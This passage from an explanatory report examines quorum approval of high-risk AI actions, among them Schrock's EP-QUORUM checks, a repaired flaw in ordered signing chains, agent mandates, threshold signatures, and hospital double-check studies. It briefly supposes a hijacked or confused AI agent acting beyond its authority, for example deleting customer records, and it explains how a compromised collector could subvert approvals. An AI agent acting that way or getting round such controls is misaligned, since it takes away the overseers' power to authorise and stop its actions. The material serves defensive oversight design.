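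The collector needs to leave out Ben's old approval because the executor rejects the whole set if any approval in it fails the final check. If the collector included Ben's approval, the executor would refuse the release even with valid approvals from Ana, Chen and Eli. In the earlier release example, the executor discarded bad replies and counted the rest. Schrock's stricter rule gives a careless collector another way to block a release. The added risk seems small, since a collector can already block one by never forwarding the request.

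### The executor's final check

Just before the release, the executor runs every check on the list against the set. All of them must pass, and a missing or unreadable item counts as a failure.

| Check | What must hold | A failure in this committee |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | They state how many approvals are necessary and who may give them | The list of approvers is empty |
| Signature | Each one fits the member's enrolled key, and the device checked a fingerprint or PIN | Someone altered Chen's reply on the way |
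| Action | Each approval covers the hash of the request about to run | Ben's approval covers version 1 |
| Role | Each member is on the list for this action, in the stated role | An engineer outside the committee signs |
| Distinct people | Nobody approves twice, and the proposer does not approve | Dara approves her own proposal |
| Distinct keys | Each approval uses a different device key | Eli's phone signs as both Eli and Chen |
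| Threshold | At least k approvals remain | Only Ana and Chen approve |
| Order, if the rules require it | Members follow the listed order, and the stated times increase | Ana comes before Chen, who is first on the list |
| Links, if the rules require them | Each approval includes a hash of the complete approval before it | Ana's approval refers to a different signature from Chen |
| Time window | Every approval falls within the limit, counted from the first | Eli approves after the limit |

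The executor repeats the collector's checks in case a dishonest collector skipped them. Even an honest collector might admit approvals that fail the final checks, because the admission rules in Schrock's draft omit some of those checks. The rules do not require the collector to compare device keys or check whether the proposer is among the approvers. A collector that followed them exactly could therefore admit two approvals from one phone, and only the executor would catch the problem.

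**The executor must get the committee's rules, like its list of approvers, from a source that the collector does not control.** Suppose an attacker takes over the collector, writes rules that require only one approval, and puts their hash into the text Ana signs. Ana reads the terms of the release and approves. If the executor checks her approval against the rules in the package, every check passes and it releases the model with only one signature. An executor that compares the package with its own copy of the rules finds that the hashes differ and refuses.

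The check in the companion draft can return "satisfied", "refuse" or "indeterminate". Schrock reserves "indeterminate" for when the executor cannot obtain something it needs, such as the current list of cancelled keys. An outage therefore delays the release and never counts as a pass. "Satisfied" means only that the approvals are in order, so the executor may still have to refuse for another reason, such as a court order that bars the release.

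Protection also depends on where the check runs, and is strongest when the system that opens access to the model runs it. Many organisations would find it easier to put a separate program between the AI agent and the credentials it uses. That stops a confused or hijacked agent, but an employee who controls the program's code can bypass it. A third arrangement only records approvals, and the action goes ahead with or without them. Schrock requires each deployment to declare which arrangement it uses, though the reference software did not yet do so in August 2026.

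### Using an approval only once

Three valid approvals should open access only once. If the developer later closes access, nobody should be able to reopen it by resending the same package. The executor therefore marks the attempt as used.

The executor must read the record and mark it in a single step that nothing can interrupt, called an atomic operation. Otherwise two copies of the executor could both read "unused" and both go ahead. If the executor crashes after marking the attempt, nobody may try again until someone has found out whether access opened, because the approvals do not authorise a second attempt.

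This protection covers only executors that share one record. In the first version of *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions*, from June 2026, Schrock claimed that an authorisation could take effect at most once "globally". By August, Schrock had narrowed the claim to executors with a shared record. A developer with separate deployment systems in Europe and America would need a shared record, or a separate request for each system.

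### The flaw in ordered approvals

Some committees want approvals in a fixed order. Chen might review the safety tests first, so that Ana can take his decision into account. EP-QUORUM's plain ordered mode compares the members with the list and checks that the stated times increase. Those times come from the texts that the collector prepared, so they do not prove who signed first. Under an ordered three-of-five rule, the mode also requires the approvals to come from the first three people on the list, rather than any three of the five.

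Earlier versions offered a chain for committees that needed to prove the order in which members signed. Each member's text contained a hash of the previous member's text. This was supposed to show that the previous member had already signed, but it didn't prove that. The flaw remained through draft 03, which Schrock posted on 19 July 2026.

The hash covered only the text the previous member would sign, not the signature. A collector could therefore write Chen's text, compute its hash and put the hash into Ana's text before either had signed. If Ana then signed on Monday and Chen on Tuesday, the collector could still present Chen's approval as the earlier one, and every hash would match.

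In draft 04, Ana's text contains a hash of Chen's complete approval, including his signature S:

link = H(label, Chen's text and S)

Nobody can feasibly predict S, so nobody can write Ana's text until Chen has signed. If Chen signs the same text a second time and gets a different valid signature, the link breaks and Ana has to sign again. Changing a label doesn't convert old chains, so members must sign new texts. The new link shows that Ana's approval depends on Chen's, but not when either of them signed or whether Ana looked at what Chen decided.

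The flaw did not let anyone forge an approval or proceed with fewer approvals than required, so it mattered only to committees that relied on the order of signing. But it survived some formal checking. In August, Schrock reported a machine-checked model in which the links formed a single line without loops, but links can meet that condition without showing the order in which people signed.

The repaired chain has no formal proof yet. Schrock lists eleven main test cases, two that software must accept and nine that it must reject, and draft 04 adds more for the new chain. Programs in JavaScript, Python and Go must agree on all of them. One team keeps all three programs in one repository, so the same misunderstanding could easily appear in each, and Schrock describes their agreement as a consistency check. A separately written Rust program passed 164 cases in July, two months before the repair,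 so its result is useful evidence only about the older rules.

### When Eli reports his phone stolen

Suppose the committee's rules allow seven days to collect approvals, each of which expires after ten days, and require the executor to wait 24 hours after the third valid approval.

| When | Event | Valid approvals of version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | Dara proposes version 2; Ana and Chen approve it | 2 |
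| Tuesday, 10:00 | Eli approves; the 24-hour wait begins | 3 |
| Wednesday, 09:00 | Eli reports his phone stolen; the organisation cancels its key | 2 |
| Wednesday, 10:00 | The wait ends; the executor checks and refuses | 2 |
| Thursday, 14:00 | Ben reviews version 2 and approves it; a new wait begins | 3 |
| Friday, 14:00 | The executor checks again and opens access once | 3 |

On Wednesday the committee has signatures from four people but still cannot release the model. Ben's signature covers version 1, and he has not seen the repaired safeguard. Dara cannot provide the missing approval because she made the proposal. Either Ben has to review version 2 and sign its hash, or Eli has to enrol a new key and approve again. Ana and Chen don't need to do anything, because their approvals cover version 2 and have not expired.

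The executor discards Eli's approval because, although he probably gave it himself on Tuesday, the executor has no safe way to confirm that. A thief who also knew Eli's PIN could sign on Wednesday and write Tuesday's time in the text. An outside log that recorded the signature on Tuesday would rule that out, but it would not rule out a theft on Monday that Eli noticed two days later. Eli can sign again in a minute, so there is little reason to rely on the old signature.

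If the executor had opened access on Tuesday, a theft on Wednesday would not make that release improper. Schrock separates judging a past approval from authorizing a new action. A log can show that an approval met the rules when the executor accepted it, but the executor must apply the current rules and the current list of cancelled keys before any new action. An offline auditor could easily miss this distinction because the directory entry for Eli's key was valid on the date in the text.

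### Cancelling a key, an authority or an approval

Revocation in this committee could mean any of three things. If Eli's key is no longer safe, the organisation ends the key's entry in the directory. If a member leaves the committee, the organisation must change the list of approvers. If Ana changes her mind about the release, only her approval of that release must be revoked, and her key and seat are unaffected.

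In Schrock's design, changing the list invalidates earlier approvals, because the list is part of the committee's rules and every approval contains a hash of those rules. If the organisation removed Eli from the committee on Wednesday instead of cancelling his key, Ana and Chen would have to approve again. That could be reasonable, since they agreed to decide alongside particular colleagues, but a committee in a hurry might not expect it.

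*Portable Revocation Statements for Action-Bound Authorization Artifacts* (Schrock, 2026) proposes withdrawing an approval with a signed statement that names the authorisation and the action it covered. Anyone can check the statement without contacting a server. However, it helps only if it reaches the executor, and an attacker who controls the connection could withhold it. Requiring the executor to confirm the approval's current status before acting is safer, because the action doesn't go ahead if no confirmation arrives.

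### Choosing time limits

An expiry time limits how long a forgotten approval stays usable. A short window between the first and last approvals gives an attacker less time to steal a key or deceive someone. Once Ana and Chen have approved, an attacker who wants the release needs only one more member. EP-QUORUM's 15-minute default makes sense for limiting that attacker's time.

A waiting period after the last approval instead gives people time to notice a theft. In the example, Eli's report arrived an hour before the wait ended. Neither of Schrock's drafts has such a period, so a committee would have to add one and adjust the other limits to fit. In the companion draft's example, an approval expires 15 minutes after the collector issues the text, so with a 24-hour wait every approval would expire before the executor could use it. The expiry time has to cover both the review and the wait, with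 some margin for a replacement approval such as Ben's.

Schrock's EP-QUORUM sets a minimum time only for reading. An executor may discount an approval given too soon after the member first opened the request. The collector can sign its record of when the member opened the request and approved it, so that any later change can be detected.

A waiting period suits actions that nobody can fully undo. If the forty companies in the earlier example use the model through the developer's servers, the developer can close access after a mistake. But if they download the model file, a report on Thursday that Eli's phone was stolen on Monday comes too late to help. A committee should have a different rule for actions that reduce risk, since it would hardly want to wait 24 hours before stopping an agent that is deleting customer records.

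### Signers that read the action themselves

A matching hash shows that the executor has the text the members approved, but that text may not accurately describe what the system will do. For example, all ten checks can pass on a request to open access to forty companies even if the configuration file opens access to everyone.

*Intent-Bound Authorization for Cryptocurrency Withdrawals Under Backend Compromise* (Syed, Khan and Akrama, 2026) addresses this gap for exchanges that hold customers' cryptocurrency. Its design, IWAP, is intended for cases where an attacker controls the server that prepares payments. The customer confirms the recipient, amount, currency and network. A separate authority signs a record of these details and sends it directly to several independent signers. When the server proposes a transaction, the signers decode its bytes to work out who would receive what. They hold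 the payment if anything differs from the record or if they cannot interpret part of the transaction.

Before the signers release a signature, a shared record marks the customer's instruction as used and counts the payment toward a spending limit. Operations that change who controls a wallet go through a different approval path even if they move no money, because such an operation could otherwise hand over the whole wallet.

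IWAP's signers are programs with access to a signing key, and their agreement does not replace a person's approval. Independent programs of this kind could still help a release committee by reading the configuration that the deployment system is about to load, listing the companies it gives access to and the safeguards it turns off, and comparing that list with the approved request. Decoding a deployment would probably be harder than decoding a payment, which has only a few fields. A committee could start with the parts that software reads reliably, such as the list of customers, and have a person check the rest.

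The protection depends on at least one honest signer in every group that can produce a signature. If any three of five signers can produce one, the protection holds with up to two corrupt signers. But if all five run the same faulty decoder, they will all make the same mistake.

Syed and colleagues tested part of the design in a Python program. It accepted all 3,000 proper requests and rejected all 1,200 improper ones, which covered twelve types of fault, such as a changed recipient or a repeated instruction. When they sent 64 requests at once, each charging 20 units against a shared limit of 100, the program accepted exactly five in each of 20 runs. When they removed seven of the checks one at a time, a request designed to exploit the gap got through each time, which suggests that none of the seven was redundant.

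In the most informative test, the attacker had the key of the authority that records customers' wishes. False instructions passed because nothing distinguished them from real ones, but the spending limit still held. With limits of 100, 250 and 500 units, the attacker obtained payments of 90, 225 and 450, and the rest went on reserved fees. A release committee could similarly limit the executor to opening access to five companies in the first week, however many approvals it receives.

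The designers invented all the requests, and the program ran on a single machine without real transactions or signing hardware. The results show that the checks work together as intended, but not how often a determined attacker would fail.

In IWAP, cancelling an instruction stops new signatures but doesn't recall one that the signers have already released, which somebody may still be able to use. The charge against the spending limit therefore stays in place until the payment settles or becomes impossible. A timeout isn't enough to remove the charge, since a payment that seems to have failed may go through later.

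### Mandates signed in advance

Committees cannot approve every step an agent takes. In *Agent Authenticator*, a person sets limits in advance by signing a mandate. The mandate lists the agent's key, the services the agent may contact, the actions it may take, an expiry time and the actions that need fresh approval. For each action that needs fresh approval, the person's device shows a summary of the action, and the person's signature covers only that action.

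The service that receives a request checks, in order, that:

- the agent's key is registered and nobody has revoked it
- the request is meant for this service and answers a fresh challenge
- the signature is valid
- a counter has gone up since the last request
- the mandate matches the registered one, has not expired and permits the action
- the agent's hardware protects the key well enough
- a person has approved the action, if the mandate requires it.

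The counter helps to detect copied keys. If two devices use the same key, one will eventually send a number that the service has already passed, and the service then revokes the key. An agent may delegate part of its task to another agent only under a narrower mandate, so delegation cannot increase authority.

The design has one approver for each mandate, so a release committee would have to add EP-QUORUM's checks on threshold, distinct people and distinct keys. The committee would also have to treat the mandate itself as a high-risk decision, because whoever leaves "release a model" off the list of actions that need fresh approval has in effect approved every later release. Ganesan, the designer, has not built a full version, so there are no results on how well the system works or whether people read the summaries.

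### Approvals linked in sequence

Agents often pass a task along a chain, and by the end nobody can tell whether a person authorised the work. *HDP* (Dalugoda, 2026) addresses this with a token that records a person's authorisation. Each agent in the chain adds a signed entry about what it did, and changing or removing an entry invalidates the signatures on later ones.

For a joint decision, Ana would issue a token, and Chen would issue another that identifies Ana's as its parent. The executor verifies both tokens, the link between them, and their membership in the same session. Rules that accept any three of five members are not yet supported, but are planned for a later version. If Eli came between Ana and Chen in the sequence and then dropped out, Chen's token would link to a token that no longer counted, and Chen would have to issue a new one. EP-QUORUM's unordered mode avoids this because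 no approval depends on another.

The link in HDP also resembles the one that Schrock had to repair, because it contains the earlier token's identifier rather than a hash of the complete signed token. If somebody chose the identifier of Ana's token in advance, Chen could apparently sign before her and the link would still be valid. The tokens show that both people authorised something in the same session, which may be enough for many purposes, but a committee that needs proof of who signed first should not rely on them.

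An HDP token is also less exact about what the person authorised. It describes their intention in ordinary language, along with limits such as the tools an agent may use, and Dalugoda leaves other software to judge whether an action fits. For example, "Release the model to our partners" could cover version 1 or version 2 of the model. In the current version of HDP, the issuer's key signs all the agents' entries, so an entry shows that the issuer recorded a step, but not that a particular agent took it.

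HDP has no list of revoked tokens. To check a token, the executor needs only a public key, the session's identifier and a clock, so a machine can do it without a network connection. A token lasts 24 hours by default, and Dalugoda recommends a lifetime of minutes where security matters more. After Eli reported his phone stolen, the committee would have to end the session or wait for his token to expire. A wait of a few minutes is tolerable, but with tokens that short, three people who need a week to read a safety report could not form a quorum before their approvals expired.

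## How a person's approval differs from a cryptographic share

Dalugoda plans to use threshold signatures for k-of-n approval in HDP. Using cryptographic shares as votes goes back to Shamir's *How to Share a Secret*. In one of its examples, a company signs its cheques digitally and gives each executive a magnetic card holding one share of the signing key. The signing machine accepts any three cards, rebuilds the key, signs the cheque and later destroys its copy of the key.

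The use of a committee member's cryptographic share doesn't show that the member used it themselves or reviewed the action being authorized. Similarly, if a machine signs cheques only when three executives' cards are inserted, a signed cheque shows that three cards were in the machine. It doesn't show whether three executives inserted them or one executive borrowed two cards from colleagues on holiday, or whether anyone looked at the amount.

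| | Partial response from a share | Person's signed approval |
|---|---|---|
| What "valid" means | It satisfies an equation | An enrolled key signed a stated action, and the committee's other checks pass |
| Can one participant replace another? | Yes, any k shares will do | Only if the rules allow it |
| What silence means | A missing response, which another holder can supply | No approval; the person may be reading, absent or unhappy |
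| What refusal means | The same as silence | A decision, which may deserve an answer |
| Do reasons matter? | No | Yes, they may change other members' minds |
| Can the participant withdraw it? | Not once someone has combined it with enough others | Yes, until the executor acts |
| What the record proves later | Enough shares took part, usually without showing whose | Which keys signed which action |

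### What "valid" means

The share check gives the same answer for the same inputs no matter who runs it or when, but whether a person's approval counts can change over time. Eli's approval counted on Tuesday but no longer counted on Wednesday, after he had reported his phone stolen.

Neither check establishes that the signer exercised judgement or approved freely. Wu and Zhang (2026) acknowledge this limit in a related design, described in *From Intent to Execution Grant*. Their specification sets conditions under which one fully specified action proposed by an AI system may be authorized to run. It does not establish that the recorded intention matches what the person wanted, or that the supporting evidence is true.

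A share holder may know even less about the text than an approver does. FROST normally takes the whole message, but Connolly and colleagues allow an application to hash a long message first. A holder who receives only the hash can do the arithmetic correctly without knowing whether the release covers forty companies or four thousand. Connolly and colleagues mention a remedy used in web encryption, which lets holders demand the original messages and compute the hash themselves.

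### Whether one participant can replace another

It is often useful for the holders of cryptographic shares to be interchangeable. *Information-Theoretic Threshold Designated-Verifier Digital Signatures for Resource-Constrained Devices* (2026) recommends threshold signatures for employees who sign off on a large purchase. Several different groups of employees can complete the signature, so no single employee can block the purchase.

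A release committee may want the opposite for some members. If only the head of security can judge the hacking tests, three approvals from other people are a poor substitute for hers. *Quantifying Trust* (2026) contains a rule of this kind for jobs that involve AI agents. The possible signers are the person who requested the job, that person's AI assistant and an underwriter. When an assistant is involved, the rule is

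release = assistant AND (underwriter OR person).

This rule requires two of three signers, and one of them must be the assistant. The person and the underwriter therefore cannot release anything on their own. The assistant and the underwriter can release something without the person's approval. A board told only that the rule is "two of three" would not learn either of these consequences.

Separate signatures make it easy to write rules that require both specific people and a minimum number of others. *Supporting Multiparty Signing over Named Data Networking* (2021) describes a system in which a rule can list required signers and add "at least k" from a second list. Threshold cryptography can achieve something similar by splitting the key in two, giving one part to the head of security and dividing the other among her colleagues.

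A threshold signature and a set of separate signatures leave different records. According to *Threshold Signatures Using Ed25519 and Ed448*, the signers of a threshold signature fix the acceptance criteria when they create it. Separate signatures give the verifier more information, but someone must specify the acceptance criteria elsewhere. A regulator with four separate approvals on file can therefore check whether a release would have passed a stricter rule, but could not tell this from a single combined signature.

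### Silence, refusal and reasons

Connolly and colleagues treat refusing to take part as misbehaviour, just like sending a malformed response, and suggest excluding participants who do either from future runs. This is sensible for a faulty server, but on a release committee it would gradually remove the members who refuse and keep those who always agree.

Schrock's executor receives a package containing a prepared text for every eligible member, whether or not the member signed it. If two members stay silent under a three-of-five rule, their texts arrive unsigned, so the executor can see who is missing but not why. A dishonest collector could withhold a signed refusal, making the member look silent. A committee that wants refusals to count should let members send them directly to the executor, or require a signed answer from everyone.

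The reason for one refusal may matter more than three approvals. If the general counsel refuses because the company lacks an export licence, her colleagues will probably reconsider, but they may not if she refuses because she dislikes the launch date. Schrock's format has a field for the proposer's reason but none for the approver's, so the committee would have to record members' reasons separately.

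For high-value decisions taken in a fixed order, Schrock recommends showing each member what earlier members decided. This shares useful information, but it also makes it easier for one member's mistake to spread to the others.

### Withdrawal and changes of membership

Once the coordinator has enough partial responses, it can produce the signature even if the holders have changed their minds. The signature verifies for as long as others accept the public key. Refreshing the shares as Boneh and colleagues describe doesn't cancel it, because their refresh is designed to keep the public key the same. A person's approval is easier to withdraw, provided the executor checks for withdrawals before it acts.

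Separate signatures and a shared key also differ in whom a change of membership affects. An organisation that uses separate signatures can revoke one member's key without involving the other signers. *Evolving Bitcoin Custody* (2023) points out that the holders of a shared key can authorise new shares and change the access rule without a transaction on the public ledger.

That convenience makes supervision harder, because a regulator who had accepted a three-of-five arrangement could not tell from later signatures that the holders had changed it to two-of-five. Former members must also delete their old shares, because any three who kept theirs could still sign.

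### What the record proves afterwards

An ordinary threshold signature hides who signed. Even an accountable signature, such as the kind Micali, Ohta and Reyzin formally define in *Accountable-Subgroup Multisignatures*, identifies only whose keys took part. Schrock's design can add some evidence about what the members saw. An approval may include a hash of the text the signing program was supposed to display, which an auditor can compare with evidence from a trusted source. A match ties that text to the action but does not prove that the text reached the screen or that the member understood it. Schrock leaves legal non-repudiation out of scope, so a valid signature does not settle whether a court would hold the member to the approval.

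### Why enough shares do not prove enough reviews

Since draft 03, EP-QUORUM has explicitly warned against treating a cryptographic share as a person's approval. Schrock argues that rebuilding a secret from k shares proves only that someone combined enough shares. It does not prove that distinct people reviewed or approved the action unless each holder separately went through the approval procedure. Schrock therefore forbids implementers from describing threshold custody of a secret as EP-QUORUM authorisation.

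Three shares could be combined without three people each deciding to approve the action. An administrator who set up the devices might have kept access to all of them. The devices might respond automatically to any well-formed request. Or three holders might have pooled their shares in an earlier emergency, and someone might have kept the rebuilt key.

Passkeys arguably have a weakness similar to that of threshold cryptography, because someone with three colleagues' phones and PINs can produce three valid approvals. Conversely, a share could be stored on a phone that displays the exact action and requires a fingerprint before using the share.

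The reply is correct, and it shows that the important difference is the procedure around the key. A share holder who enrols under her own name, reads the action, has a real chance to refuse and signs an individual approval has done what Schrock asks. HDP's planned feature would need the same steps for each person. The organisation would also have to keep the individual approvals, because an ordinary threshold signature would not show that anyone had followed the procedure.

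### The case for using both

The strongest reason to combine approvals with cryptographic shares is that approvals have no effect unless the system carrying out the action enforces them. If the deployment system alone holds the key that unlocks a model, an intruder who takes over that system can release the model without any approvals.

Suppose five departments each run a signing machine that holds one share of the key. The committee members still approve with their passkeys. Each machine receives the full set of approvals, checks it against its own copy of the rules and its own clock, and only then sends a partial response. Three of these responses produce the signature that opens access. An intruder must now obtain three approvals or take over three machines, whereas before, taking over one machine was enough.

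The combination also uses each method for what it does well. Machines that run the same check can replace one another, so the request need not go back to the committee if one breaks. The people judge the request, and their separate approvals record who decided what. Customers can check the result with a single public key, without learning the members' names.

Much of this benefit disappears if the machines trust the collector. If each one responds to a message that reads "approved", an intruder in the collector can obtain all five responses. The machines must also be separate in practice. Schrock's test for the independent operators who watch over a log requires separate administration, separate custody of keys and separate failure domains, so that one breakdown should not affect them all. Five signing machines that one administrator updates would fail that test.

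If a member stores her share on the same phone as her passkey, a thief who steals the phone gets both. The combined system can also stall in more ways, since a release needs three willing members and three working machines. A shared key offers no protection if an employee can copy the model file another way, or if the members approve because of a false safety report. The combined system seems most worthwhile where a key actually controls the action, as when the key is needed to decrypt a model or move money.

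### When to drop a bad response and when to halt

In FROST, if a holder's share fails its check during set-up, Connolly and colleagues require the holder to abort and recommend an investigation outside the protocol. A bad response during signing leads only to a new run without its sender. A bad share at set-up may mean that the dealer has given everyone bad shares, whereas a bad response may be a problem with only one holder.

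A committee can use the same distinction. It should drop a response when the fault concerns that response alone, and halt when the fault might have affected the others. An approval of last week's version belongs in the first group, as does a signature damaged on the way or a reply from someone whose term has ended. The executor or collector can discard it and ask for another. The following problems should stop the decision until someone has investigated:

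- One device key appears under two members' names, which casts doubt on the whole directory.
- A member signed under a different version of the committee's rules, and nobody can explain why.
- A member reports that her screen showed different terms from her colleague's.
- A refusal cites a safety finding that the other members have not seen.

Rejecting bad approvals on arrival, as EP-QUORUM does, can hide a pattern among them. Schrock's rules give each rejection a reason but keep the rejected approval out of the set, so an executor that receives three good approvals may have no record of twenty bad ones. The committee should keep a separate log of rejections and have someone other than the collector's operator review it.

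If any malformed message could halt a release, an outsider could block every release by sending one each time. A committee can limit this risk by halting only for authenticated evidence or a member's report, and by naming in advance who investigates a halt and who may lift it.

### What adding approvers achieves

Suppose the committee receives a request that it ought to refuse, and each of its five members wrongly approves with probability 0.05. If their mistakes are independent, the probability that at least three approve is

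10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0012.

The three terms are the probabilities that exactly three, four and five approvers make a mistake, and the 10 and the 5 count the ways to choose those approvers. The committee would wrongly approve about one such request in 860, compared with one in 20 for a single approver.

Now add a 0.02 chance of a shared fault, such as a doctored test summary, that misleads all five members. When it happens, they all approve. Otherwise the earlier calculation still applies, so the total is

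0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0012 ≈ 0.021,

or about one request in 47. The shared fault now accounts for roughly 95% of the wrongful approvals. The probabilities are illustrative, but the same pattern appears for other quorum rules:

| Rule | Independent mistakes only | With the shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| One approver | 0.05 | 0.069 |
| Three of five | 0.0012 | 0.0211 |
| Three of seven | 0.0038 | 0.0237 |
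| Four of seven | 0.0002 | 0.0202 |
| Five of nine | 0.00003 | 0.0200 |

The quorum is still worth having, since three-of-five is more than three times safer than one approver even with the shared fault. But adding approvers can't bring the total risk below 0.02. Adding two members while still requiring three approvals raises the risk, because three mistaken approvals are more likely among seven people than among five. Moving from three-of-five to five-of-nine almost eliminates the risk from independent mistakes but barely changes the total.

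Reducing the chance of the shared fault helps much more. Halving it lowers the total for the original committee to about 0.011. The company could also commission three separate test summaries, giving the first to two members, the second to another two and the third to the fifth. If each summary independently had a 0.02 chance of misleading its readers, the total would still fall to about 0.008, because one bad summary could no longer reach three members. There would be no such gain if all three summaries relied on the same faulty test software.

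Adding approvers may also make each one less careful. Schrock warns that a larger group can spread responsibility so widely that no member feels their vote is decisive. If the individual error rate in the five-member committee doubled to 0.10, the probability of three independent mistakes would rise more than sevenfold, to 0.0086.

Security proofs for threshold signatures do not account for the probability that several shares are exposed together. For example, FROST's guarantee against forgery does not cover a software flaw that exposes enough shares to sign. An organisation therefore needs to look for faults shared by its signing machines as well as those shared by its members.

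An organisation can estimate some of the numbers for its own committee. Schrock suggests testing whether members read what they sign by running drills, with their prior consent, in which the display does not match the action. The proportion who sign anyway gives a rough individual error rate, though members who expect drills may be unusually careful. Schrock also recommends tracking how often members refuse, since a committee that never refuses may be receiving only good requests or may be a formality. The organisation could test for shared faults by sending all five members the same false summary in a drill and counting how many notice.

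## Studies of people who check or approve together

Hospitals have used a form of two-person approval for decades. Before a nurse gives a high-risk drug such as insulin, a second nurse checks the details to catch anything the first one missed, as another member of a release committee would. Researchers can count how often errors get through by comparing what patients received with their medical records.

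### Double-checking medication in hospitals

Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2020), in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, searched five databases for studies published up to October 2018. They found 13 that measured the effect of double-checking or how often nurses did it, but only seven compared errors. They rated three of the 13 as good. Of those three, one found significantly fewer errors with two checkers, one found no clear difference, and one reported only how often nurses followed the policy. No study measured harm to patients. Koyama and colleagues concluded that there was too little evidence to tell whether two checkers make fewer errors than one.

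Several of the studies report odds ratios. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and an odds ratio of 1 means that two groups do not differ. Five of the comparisons give an idea of how mixed the evidence is:

| Setting | Result with two checkers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Finnish hospital, 1,058 doses | Odds of an error 56% lower | Researchers observed nurses but did not decide which doses had two checkers |
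| Australian geriatric wards, 129,234 doses | 2.12 errors per 1,000 doses, against 2.98 with one checker | Some counts relied on voluntary reports, and errors fell in every ward during the trial |
| US hospital, 5,238 insulin injections | Odds of an error 15% lower, but consistent with no effect | Nurses reported their own errors in the double-check group only |
| Simulated patient, 43 pairs of US nurses | 33% caught a wrong dose, against 9% | The two groups gave different drugs |
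| Twelve rural US hospitals | 9 of 10 errors reached the patient, against 16 of 23 with one checker | Very few errors to compare |

The insulin trial's initial odds ratio was more favourable, at 0.72, and statistically significant. But each nurse had given many injections, and when the analysts accounted for this, the ratio rose to 0.85, with a confidence interval from 0.59 to 1.21, and was no longer significant. Any experiment in which a few people each make many decisions needs the same adjustment.

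The researchers planted a wrong dose and a wrong drug in the simulation, so they knew which errors there were to find. Every pair in the double-check group caught the wrong drug, compared with 54% of the others. The figures for the wrong dose correspond to seven pairs out of 21 catching it with a second nurse, against two out of 22 without, so two-thirds of the double-checking pairs missed it. With numbers this small, a few different outcomes would have changed the result. The confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.90 to 27.74, a range from a slight disadvantage to a very large benefit.

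The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), which advises hospitals on preventing drug errors, replied to the review in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers From Using Them*. It agreed that good studies were scarce but defended the judicious use of independent checks. That seems a fair reading of the evidence, because most of the trials are too weak to rule out a useful effect, and none could reveal much about the rare catastrophic errors that most concern a committee deciding on AI.

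Nurses also have an easier question to answer than a release committee does, because they compare a syringe with a prescription that states what should be in it. A committee can compare the version number in a request with the version it reviewed in the same way, but it has no document to check when deciding whether forty companies can be trusted with a model that has strong hacking skills. Software is better than people at exact comparison. In the rural hospitals, four of the 12 errors that occurred with bar-code scanning reached the patient. These numbers are tiny, but they support the same approach as action binding, in which the executor does the exact matching so that members can concentrate on the judgement.

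### Independent and primed checks

In an independent check, the second nurse works out the answer without hearing the first nurse's. In a primed check, the first nurse shares information that may influence the second, for example by saying "five milligrams, right?" while holding out the syringe.

Westbrook and colleagues (2021), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, measured how often each kind of check occurred. Observers followed 298 nurses on nine wards of a children's hospital as the nurses gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients, and recorded each check as it happened. A reviewer who did not know how the nurses had checked a dose then compared the observations with the patient's records to find errors.

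Hospital policy required two checkers for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses checked 36 of them independently and 3,296 with priming, and the other 231 had an incomplete check or none. An audit of completed double-checks would therefore have shown 93.5% compliance, even though nurses checked only 1% of the doses independently.

The required checks had no significant association with errors (odds ratio 0.89, confidence interval 0.65 to 1.21). The data are consistent with a moderate benefit or a small disadvantage. This result is evidence about primed checks, since only 36 doses were checked independently, far too few to judge independent checks.

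Policy required only one nurse for 1,577 doses, but nurses chose to ask a colleague to check 416 of them. Errors were less likely in those 416 doses (odds ratio 0.71), and those that occurred tended to be less serious. Perhaps a nurse who asks for help has a specific doubt, so the colleague knows what to examine. But nurses who ask may also be more careful in other ways, and an observational study cannot separate the two explanations.

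Koyama and colleagues found a little direct support for independent checks in the simulated trial, where nurses caught both planted errors more often with them than with primed checks. They doubt that any hospital check is fully independent, because the second nurse knows whose work it is and may trust an experienced colleague.

A release committee can prime its members just as easily. The chair might forward the request with a note that the security team has no objections, or the workflow program might show green ticks beside the names of three members who have already approved. Schrock's advice to show members their colleagues' earlier decisions carries the same risk.

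A committee could avoid much of the problem by collecting each member's provisional answer and reasons before revealing anyone else's. The members would then read the reasons, discuss them and sign. This takes longer, which is a serious objection on a ward. Double-checks in the children's hospital took an average of 6.4 minutes each, or 107 hours per thousand doses. A committee that decides on a few releases a year has time for this.

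Independent reading mainly helps with mistakes that begin with one person. It would not protect members who all receive the same false safety report, as in the earlier calculation of a shared fault.

### Why a second check becomes a formality

Koyama and colleagues draw three reasons why double checks can fail from interviews and other qualitative work. The first is diffusion of responsibility, where each person relies on the other. A nurse preparing a dose may take less care because a colleague will check it, while the colleague assumes the dose is already right. The second is routine, since people stop paying attention to a task they have done hundreds of times. The third is deference, when a junior nurse notices a senior nurse's mistake and does not correct it. Researchers saw such deference during the simulated trial.

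Interviews can show that these things happen, but they don't reliably show how often, so a committee can't use them to put a number in its own risk estimate. Deference should still worry a committee that includes the chief executive and someone who reports to her, because she decides that person's salary even though each has one vote.

Working conditions also affect how well people check. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, reviewed 14 studies of why nurses skip the second check or fail to do it independently. The causes included interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded medication rooms, having no second nurse nearby, and believing the dose was not risky enough to need checking. They attribute most of this to how hospitals organise the work, so telling people to be more careful is unlikely to be enough.

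Four of the 14 studies tried to improve compliance. Visual reminders combined with training, regular feedback and audits based on bar-code records all seemed to help, but the evaluations were limited and inconsistent. Zhao and colleagues point out that researchers often count a documented second check as a proper one. A company could make the same mistake with signed approvals.

Even when people do a double-check, they may check very little. *Opioid Room of Horrors* describes a simulation in which hospital staff looked for hazards while preparing an opioid. Participants found or avoided a median of six of the eight hazards, but they performed a median of only one of the seven items in the double-check. Just under half checked the dose, and fewer than 30% performed any given one of the other six items.

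A release committee could ask members to answer questions instead of approving with a single click. A form with blank boxes could ask each member which safeguards stay switched on and when access ends. Anyone who had not read the request would then have to look up the answers. Members could still copy from one another, so the form would work best if they filled it in separately. It would also have to be short, because members would soon fill in a long form out of routine.

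### Two officials and a bribe

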